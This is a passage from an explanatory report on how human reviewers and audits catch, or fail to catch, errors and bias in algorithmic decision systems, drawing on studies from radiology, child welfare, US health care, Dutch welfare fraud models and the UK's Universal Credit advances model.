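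The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia, so a clinician could in principle have seen that something was wrong.

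| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, explanations made the drop in accuracy 2.3 points smaller, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would still have been about four points less accurate than without AI.

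Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second increase was not significant.

### Seeing how the model works

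Rudin advises using models that people can read rather than relying on post-hoc explanations such as heatmaps. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models help people catch mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model trained once on past sales. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight features, but every participant could see all eight for each apartment.

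The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. The researchers therefore included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The same happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels. On ordinary apartments, all the groups with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but would have done better still by copying the model's prediction.

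Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't. With the warning, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them essentially disappeared.

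The participants were laypeople guessing prices. An inspector who works with the same readable model every day might learn its weaknesses. The researchers knew which apartment would fool the model because they could read its weights. A readable model may therefore be more useful for finding its general faults than for reviewing cases one by one.

### Selective adherence

A reviewer may also accept advice more readily about some people than about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made a decision about a teacher's job after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

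In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert. The researchers therefore reported no evidence of automation bias, which their design measured as extra deference to a machine. Participants might still have given bad advice too much weight, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise found no significant difference when they labelled the same predictions "Model" for some participants and "Human Expert" for others.

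The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it occurred with both human and algorithmic advice. It did not appear in the third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between officials and the public.

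Selective adherence can make a system unfair even if the model's errors are spread evenly across groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and reviewers dismiss 50 of the flags in one group and 30 in the other. After review, 50 people in the first group and 70 in the second are still wrongly flagged, a difference that an audit of the model alone would miss.

### A glitch in Allegheny County

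Researchers planted the errors in these experiments, and the participants' answers affected nobody, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a system in actual use showed wrong scores to child welfare hotline workers. These workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. The county trained the models on records from 2010 to 2014. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes no retraining during the study period, which ended in December 2017.

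Because of a technical fault, some database queries returned zeros instead of the correct values. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and recalculated scores. Their data, which began in January 2015, covered 11,802 reports on which workers had a choice.

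The workers did use the tool, because they still investigated about 45% of reports but chose more of the high-scoring cases and fewer of the low-scoring ones. Yet their decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The extra attention seems to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

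The workers did less well with scores that were too high. If the score for predicted risk of placement was 18 or higher, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they were only slightly more likely to override a wrong label than a right one. Some of the families labelled by mistake may have needed an investigation for other reasons. The finding matters for the benefits agency because the people it checks unnecessarily are in a similar position to the families whose scores were too high.

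Which errors people correct may depend on which mistakes they fear most. For a hotline worker, missing an abused child is a terrible mistake, while a needless visit may seem like a precaution. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges tended to discount recommended sentences that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

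It is also unclear whether the hotline workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. Someone who gives weight to both the score and the family's file will automatically end up closer to the correct score when the file is right and the score is wrong. The workers could therefore protect some families from the glitch without doing anything to get it repaired. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although workers might also have trusted that display and stopped looking at the original records.

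### Why the hotline workers did better

An important reason is that the workers had a separate source of information. They heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history when the tool was reading zeros. Staff who see only a score, or a summary based on the same faulty data, cannot check it this way. In the Dutch benefits system, the staff who checked selected applications saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so they could not compare the two.

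But having other information cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the radiologists followed the wrong suggestion even with the mammogram in front of them. The hotline workers had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well. The workers could also override the score, though sometimes only with a supervisor's agreement.

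The type of task may also matter. Researchers have mostly observed automation bias in diagnosis and in work such as flying, where an expert could in principle find the right answer. In forecasting, they more often observe algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The hotline workers were forecasting harm to children, so they may have been less inclined to defer to the algorithm from the outset. The study was retrospective and not randomised, so it cannot show how much each of these factors contributed.

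### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks it is dangerous for the law to depend on human involvement, although the usual conclusion from the Allegheny study is that governments should keep people involved. Green examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers can override the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information themselves.

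Green argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on every recommendation. Officials usually have discretion already, and they often use it badly. US judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception.

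The other half of the argument is that ineffective oversight reassures the public and lawmakers that a flawed tool is safe, so governments adopt tools they would otherwise reject. It also shifts the blame for a bad outcome from the managers who bought the tool to the front-line worker who failed to override it.

Green illustrates the false reassurance with the case of Eric Loomis, whose COMPAS score was part of the reasoning behind his prison term. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, so a score is pointless if it may only accompany decisions that would have been the same without it.

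Under some official guidance, a decision should count as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overriding. The arithmetic at the start of this section gives another reason to distrust such guidance. An agency could satisfy it by overriding recommendations at random, which would make decisions worse whenever the model is right more often than wrong.

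It is also hard to show that automation bias affected a particular decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems and says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. In hiring, this includes protecting people from discrimination, and EU law has tended to judge discrimination by context more than by statistics. When there is no agreed correct decision, it is hard to show that a reviewer decided wrongly because of the machine.

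Green proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green does not want to abandon human review and leave algorithms to decide alone.

### Designing review so that it works

Several findings suggest that better design can improve oversight. The cleanest evidence is for the warning about unusual apartments, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues assigned it at random. In their third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's, and those who could see the model's weights were no longer worse at correcting it than those who could not. Asking reviewers for their own judgment first is therefore promising, although this evidence comes from comparing separate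 experiments. Neither measure would catch every error. A warning about unusual cases would not flag the applicant wrongly listed as having a second job that belongs to a namesake, because having two jobs is ordinary.

The strongest field evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in another US child protection agency with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal from home within two years. The tool was a form of logistic regression trained on past records, and the paper describes no refitting during the trial. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

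Children in families for whom the score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that, with the score, they spent less effort going through family history and paid more attention to what had changed in the family. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were also about half as large, but these reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

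Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because the law and practical constraints ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided. They also did not plant any wrong scores, so the trial shows that combining human judgment with a score can improve decisions, but not how often workers would catch a faulty score. Still, this is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt a tool. The trial weakens the claim that human oversight cannot work, but it does not answer the objection to laws that rely on oversight without evidence that it works.

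Results from hiring are mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured gender fairness with a score on which higher is better. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them, but recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations scored 0.813. The fairest results came from searches that recruiters did by hand after looking through the AI's list. By contrast, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who apparently made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. The paper warns against concluding that less discretion is always better, and says reviewers need time, authority and information to correct a system.

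An agency could test its reviewers without putting anyone at risk. It could mix old, settled cases into the daily work, give some of them deliberately wrong scores, and count how often reviewers override the wrong scores and the right ones. These rates would give $h$ and $f$ in the earlier formula. The test would work only for cases where the agency is confident of the correct answer, and reviewers might behave differently if they could recognise the test files.

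### Feeling fairly treated

People who receive decisions may know things that no reviewer does, such as whether they ever worked for an employer listed in their file. But most experiments on recipients measure how fair a decision seems to them, not whether they can find out that it is wrong.

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a loan scenario in which an algorithm was involved in the decision. They varied how much was at stake and whether there was an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest the outcome. Explanations made people more satisfied with the information they received, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), this means that the mere presence of oversight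 may not be enough to make a decision seem fairer. But the 267 people were divided among several versions of the scenario, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

An earlier experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) had less encouraging results for appeals. It compared several ways of appealing a social media platform's content moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision itself, but also to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the aim of moderating content. An appeal form limited to errors in the data would leave most of those complaints unanswered. The results may not carry over to loans or benefits, because content moderation does not distribute anything scarce and people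 may expect less from a platform's appeals than from a lender's.

Neither result shows whether an appeal would correct a mistake. The applicant with the namesake might receive a clear letter that names an official, explains the score and describes how to appeal. They might think this was fair and wait for a check that should never have happened. Someone else might be furious about a correct decision. A survey of applicants' satisfaction with the letters would therefore not show the agency which decisions were wrong.

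Research on medical explanations has the same gap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* singles out an experiment with 118 people as especially rigorous. That experiment measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, and counterfactual explanations scored higher on these than LIME and another method. In a separate survey, 97 clinicians also gave a common type of heatmap high ratings for trust and clarity. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw heatmaps too, but they still followed the biased model.

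*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that researchers should study explanations in relation to people's right to contest decisions, not as an end in themselves. The explanations would also have to cover why the system was built and why it is used. For the benefits agency, this might mean telling applicants why the agency predicts inspectors' verdicts, and that it counts employers from a payroll file. An applicant who knows about the payroll file can look there for a mistake. The paper is a proposal and does not test whether such explanations lead to better challenges.

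Researchers could give some participants a decision based on a false record and others a decision based on a true one, then count how many in each group contest it. A useful explanation would increase challenges mainly in the first group. The experiment should also include the officials who hear the appeals, because an official who sees the original score may defer to it, as the radiologists deferred to a suggestion. But an appeal can include a payslip or an employer's letter, which gives the official information independent of the model, as the county's records did for the hotline workers.

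## What audits of systems in use have found

An applicant with a payslip can show that their own file is wrong, but some faults can't be seen in any single file. Suppose the benefits agency checks 2% of applicants in one district and 4% in another, although errors are equally common in both. An applicant checked in the second district would see nothing unusual. A lawyer with 100 clients from each district would expect two checks in one group and four in the other, a difference that chance often produces. With 5,000 people from each district, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, and chance alone would almost never produce that difference. Only someone who can compare thousands of files will notice the unequal treatment, usually the agency itself or an auditor it lets in.

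### What different kinds of access reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can run chosen inputs through a system and look at the outputs. White-box access adds all of the model's internal workings, and grey-box access adds some of them. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

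An auditor with black-box access to the benefits agency's system could submit invented applications that differ only in postcode and learn that one district raises the score. The auditor would miss the payroll import that counts some salaries twice, because invented applications never pass through it. That fault would be visible in the source code. Queries also could not show that inspectors used to visit North more often than South, though the training records might.

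Casper and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on queries alone when auditing a system. Nobody can try every input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases and leave the underlying fault in place. When an audit does find a problem, the outputs reveal little about its cause. The researchers suggest that organisations that fear leaks let auditors work on the premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or through an interface that prevents copying.

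*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, though an audit may need more. With black-box access, an auditor can query a system to see how it would behave, whatever type of model it contains, before it affects anyone. If the system is self-learning, though, the results may be out of date after it is next retrained.

Much of the case for white-box access concerns large generative models, where auditors search for rare inputs that trigger harmful behaviour. A model that scores people on a fixed set of recorded facts probably has fewer such inputs. For these systems, the records around the model may well be more useful to auditors than its weights, as they certainly were in the best-known audit of an allocation algorithm.

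### A model that predicted costs instead of need

Many health systems in the United States run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The score came from a model trained on past insurance data. The study does not describe the model being refitted on patients the programme had selected, so it is not evidence about feedback loops.

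The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The model scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers also had each patient's costs, diagnoses and laboratory results for the year the score was meant to predict.

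They used a test related to calibration. A score $R$ is unbiased with respect to an outcome $Y$ if White patients ($W$) and Black patients ($B$) with the same score have the same outcome on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, W] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, B].$$

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly equal costs in the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost 5,147 dollars and White patients 4,995. But Black patients were clearly less healthy than White patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

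Both results are possible because the health system spent about 1,800 dollars a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As possible reasons, Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on barriers such as transport and childcare, on lower trust in doctors, and on how doctors treat Black patients. The model did not use race, and it predicted its proxy target, cost, quite accurately. A Black patient who asked about a low score could have received a faithful explanation based on last year's claims, but it would not have shown that an equally sick White patient scored higher.

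According to the study, removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin are equally ill. The simulation uses illnesses from the year being predicted, which would not be known when the prediction is made. The figure is therefore a better measure of the size of the gap than of what a repair could achieve.

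Better evidence for that comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, and tested each model on patients it had not seen. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
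| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The resulting model was better at finding sick patients, whom the programme was meant to serve, and worse at finding expensive ones.

The study also offers some evidence about human review, because doctors saw extra information about the patients and could account for illnesses that the score underrated. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues think doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). If the patients with the worst predicted health had been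 chosen, 29.2% would have been Black.

### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), by Sendhil Mullainathan, compares the health model study, which he co-wrote, with an earlier experiment on employers. He and Marianne Bertrand had answered real job advertisements with invented résumés and found that a white-sounding name increased calls for interview by 50%. The experiment took months of faxes and voicemail. It did not show that any particular firm was at fault, and nobody knew a reliable way to change the managers' behaviour. Auditing the health model was a routine statistical exercise by comparison, and the researchers soon built a prototype fix. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan had earlier argued that algorithms make discrimination far easier to detect if the right safeguards are in place.

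After the researchers contacted the model's maker, the maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A training programme for doctors or managers is unlikely to achieve that in a few months. But this was a trial on the maker's data. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to see the improvements in a later version, and Mullainathan reports that many health systems accepted free help with building a fairer model. Neither account gives the number of patients who gained a place.

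The comparison with employers is also not entirely fair to people, because the researchers studied the managers from outside and the health model from inside. Someone with a firm's complete hiring records could learn a good deal about its managers too. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this with either people or algorithms. It looks for decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended this or considered group membership. However, an auditor can rerun an algorithm on altered cases as often as they like, and one change to the algorithm affects every later decision.

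Auditing and correcting the health model depended on several conditions. The scores had been stored along with the claims and later outcomes. A hospital that used the model provided the data, so the researchers did not need the maker's permission, and they had no contact with the maker until they had finished the analysis. Medical records supplied a measure of illness separate from the model's target. The maker was also willing to change its product. Mullainathan calls more generally for carefully stored data and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, but concedes that the United States had no such regulation.

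So the claim seems right about a biased model that meets those conditions. How often real systems meet them is another matter.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used a self-learning model to choose which recipients of long-term social assistance to re-examine. Staff periodically retrained it, and in 2019 it led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations, although it never officially left the pilot stage. The city's Court of Audit criticised the model's governance in 2021, and Rotterdam stopped using it that year. In 2023 journalists at Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine *Wired*, published an investigation based on the training data, the code and the model. They had asked dozens of cities for such material, and only Rotterdam agreed to share its code.

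The investigation found that Rotterdam's model performed poorly and picked people from vulnerable groups, such as migrants and single mothers, much more often than one would expect. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) traces this bias at least partly to the training data, which came from people experts had chosen to investigate. The city had the access and records that an outside auditor would want, and it had built tools to measure unequal effects on different groups, but the staff who ran the model never applied them.

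Checking combinations of features would not have been simple either. The model used 315 features, which form 49,455 pairs, and a single mother's profile combines about five features.

Buszydlik and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, then asked how much explanation tools could have helped. They used a method from safety engineering that maps who controls a process and looks for ways in which control can fail. They identified five hazards:

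- The data were poor or biased, and some features were unsuitable for profiling people.
- Staff could not interpret the model's output well enough to correct it.
- The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them.
- Recipients might hesitate to complain, because they depended on the benefit and could hardly argue with a model.
- The model could select the same person repeatedly, even after an investigation had found nothing wrong.

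They conclude that explanation tools could reasonably reduce only two of the five problems, judging from their discussion those with interpretation and complaints. Even there the help is limited. When they tried a common method for generating counterfactual explanations, some of its advice required changing as many as 70 features. They also suggest telling recipients how to lower their scores, for example by attending appointments, but this form of recourse doesn't give recipients a way to contest a wrong record.

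Explanation is sometimes the wrong remedy, as when an algorithm repeatedly selects the same person for investigation. A person's recorded features may hardly change between rounds, so someone with a high score will probably get another. Retraining may not prevent this, because one more cleared file among thousands has little effect on a model. The person would merely receive the same accurate explanation each time. Buszydlik and colleagues would rather have staff check how often the city has already investigated someone, which requires no understanding of the model.

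The figure of two in five is a judgment rather than a measurement, because the researchers worked from published documents, the hazards are scenarios of what could go wrong, and somebody else might have divided them into four or eight. However, the researchers assumed ideal explanation tools, which real ones are not. They also point out that a simpler type of model would not have removed most of the hazards, and that most people could not read even a plain weighted sum of 315 features.

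### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on it in 2025. The city trained the model on past investigations and chose a type of model that people can interpret. It limited the model to 15 features, leaving out nationality and gender. In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers gave some training cases more weight and others less until the difference had largely disappeared.

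Amsterdam then piloted Smart Check on real applications. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants, and it was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in late 2023.

This supports Mullainathan's claim that bias is easier to find in an algorithm than in people, but gives less support to his claim that it is easier to fix. The city found the original bias before launch and the new one during a short pilot, which would be hard to do with a department of caseworkers. Amsterdam had the records and full access, and it wanted to change the model, but the repair moved the bias to other people. The city had nothing like the medical records in the health study. Its only evidence of who deserved an investigation was what earlier investigations had found, with the gaps that selective labels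 produce.

Stopping the pilot was itself a correction, and probably an easier one than stopping a system that a department had relied on for years.

### The UK liver score

People can disagree about what a system should count even when everyone can see how it works. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates donor organs in the UK, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score for livers. For each patient on the list, the score estimates how much of the next five years they would live with the available liver and without it. Patients with a larger difference have priority. The formula is published, and the system was trained once, on the records of past patients, so its weights do not change with each new case.

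Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4.7 of the next five years with the liver and 3.5 without it, a benefit of 1.2 years. A 60-year-old would live 4.2 years with it and 1.5 without it, a benefit of 2.7 years, so the 60-year-old comes first. The younger patient might have gained another 30 years after that, but the score only includes the first five.

The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that some liver specialists thought younger patients had almost no chance of a high score, however ill they were. In 2024, Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas argued that the five-year limit, which looked like a minor technical choice, could determine who lives. The score was still in use then.

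An audit can show that younger patients wait longer or score lower, but not that this is a bias. That depends on whether an allocation scheme should count years of survival beyond the fifth, and whether it should put the patients most likely to die soon ahead of those with the most to gain. In the health study, hardly anyone would defend cost as the right measure of sickness. Here people disagree about what the scheme should aim for, and a better model of five-year survival would not resolve that disagreement.

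### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) audits its own model for scoring requests for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives, and DWP paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record of the system, describes a trained classifier that scores requests before payment. Staff then decide on the requests with high scores.

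DWP was slow to publish evidence about the model's fairness. In one answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, it declined to release its trial results because fraudsters could use them. In another, also on Parallel Parliament, it reported that its bias assessments had raised no concerns. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, was not satisfied. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that DWP then promised to publish its analysis.

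The result, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), is unusually informative for an audit by the system's owner. It reports that staff don't know whether the model selected a request, which should reduce automation bias. Staff also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk, so DWP learns something about the cases it would otherwise miss. The model was 2.9 times as good as a random sample at finding requests that staff judged fraudulent.

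DWP published two ratios for each group, both relative to a comparison group. The first compares how often the model referred the groups' requests, and the second compares how often staff then refused the referred requests. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused the request. DWP considers a result good when the two ratios are consistent, for example when a group's requests are referred more often and those referrals are also more often correct.

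Neither ratio directly shows how often people faced a needless referral, meaning one after which staff approved the payment. One can work this out with an assumption. If $\rho$ is the referral ratio, $\kappa$ is the ratio of correct referrals, and $c$ is the share of correct referrals in the comparison group, then needless referrals per applicant differ by a factor of

$$\rho \, \frac{1 - \kappa c}{1 - c}.$$

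DWP's assessment does not give $c$. The last column of the table assumes that it is one half.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Needless referrals per applicant, if $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.3 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.5 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 4.0 times |
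| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.5 times |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.5 times |

The model clearly worked badly for older applicants, whom it referred more often and with less success, as DWP acknowledges. DWP also reports a referral ratio of 49 for people aged 66 and over, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. Whatever the value of $c$, non-UK nationals with a legitimate request were held up at more than twice the rate per applicant of UK nationals, even though referrals were correct about as often for both groups. Some people would call the model fair to both groups because a referral means the same thing for each.

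Referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single claimants, which suggests that the model referred too many couples. If more than about 21% of referrals of single claimants were correct, couples had more needless referrals than single claimants, despite having fewer referrals overall. DWP seems mistaken to count these figures as a good result just because both ratios are below one.

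The UK's Department for Work and Pensions concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal. It kept the model running and promised to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that could be tested, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. DWP requires a response rate of at least 70%. Public Law Project, a legal charity, had argued that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and some nationalities. The published figures support the complaint about age. They cannot settle the complaint about disability, because they cover reported illness, which is not the same as disability in law. People who reported an illness had far fewer referrals.

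The measure of accuracy is also weak, because a referral counts as correct if an official refused the payment. If officials were stricter with foreigners, they would refuse more legitimate requests from them, and the model's referrals of foreigners would look more accurate than they were. An audit that relies on officials' decisions in this way can reproduce their bias.

### An inquiry behind closed doors and a new test

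The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, also looked into the advances model. DWP showed the authority's staff classified data during a visit, much as Casper and colleagues recommend for sensitive systems. The authority closed the case in August 2026. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that effective safeguards are in place.

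The health model, which did not use race either, shows why the first of these assurances is not enough. DWP's figures show a large difference in referrals by nationality. If the model does not use nationality, other features must produce that difference. The authority may have seen evidence that resolves this, and the figures for EU citizens may differ from those for all non-UK nationals, but outsiders cannot check because the evidence is secret.

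The model's benefit appears modest. In a letter reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's top official put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP credits other changes with preventing much more fraud. The 7,000 rejections are few compared with 1.4 million advances in a single year, which makes it harder to justify needless referrals on the grounds of large savings.

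In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave no rates, but said it was expanding Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims that may be incorrect.

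Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for those reviews, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true if a review does not count as an investigation. But then an auditor who asks about investigations will not learn about the model, and has to know the department's vocabulary to ask about reviews instead.

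### Need, later harm and the people affected

Even a good audit is limited by the records it uses. Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness partly by diagnoses, and patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them. Black patients in their study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, although they were sicker. Some of their illnesses may therefore be missing from the records, which would make the real gap in illness larger than the measured one. A model that predicts diagnosed conditions would have part of the same problem. The study's laboratory results help, but only for patients who had a test.

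Audits also tend to leave out what happens to people after a decision. DWP reports that legitimate requests referred by the model had a median delay of one day, compared with none for requests without a referral. A median does not describe the people who waited longest, who may have been out of food or behind on rent. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the effect of repeated case reviews on a claimant with a history of suicidal thoughts. There is no indication that a model selected her. If one had, an audit like DWP's would have recorded whether the referral was correct but not the harm to her.

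Finally, an audit may prove that a system wronged many people without identifying any of them. In the health study, the list of patients who would otherwise have entered the programme depends on which target replaces the original. A model for avoidable costs would give a different list from a model for chronic conditions, and neither list would establish who deserved a place. Similarly, about 100 of the 200 people in the second district would not have been checked at the lower rate, but the figures don't show which 100.

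## The Dutch benefits risk model, 2013 to 2020

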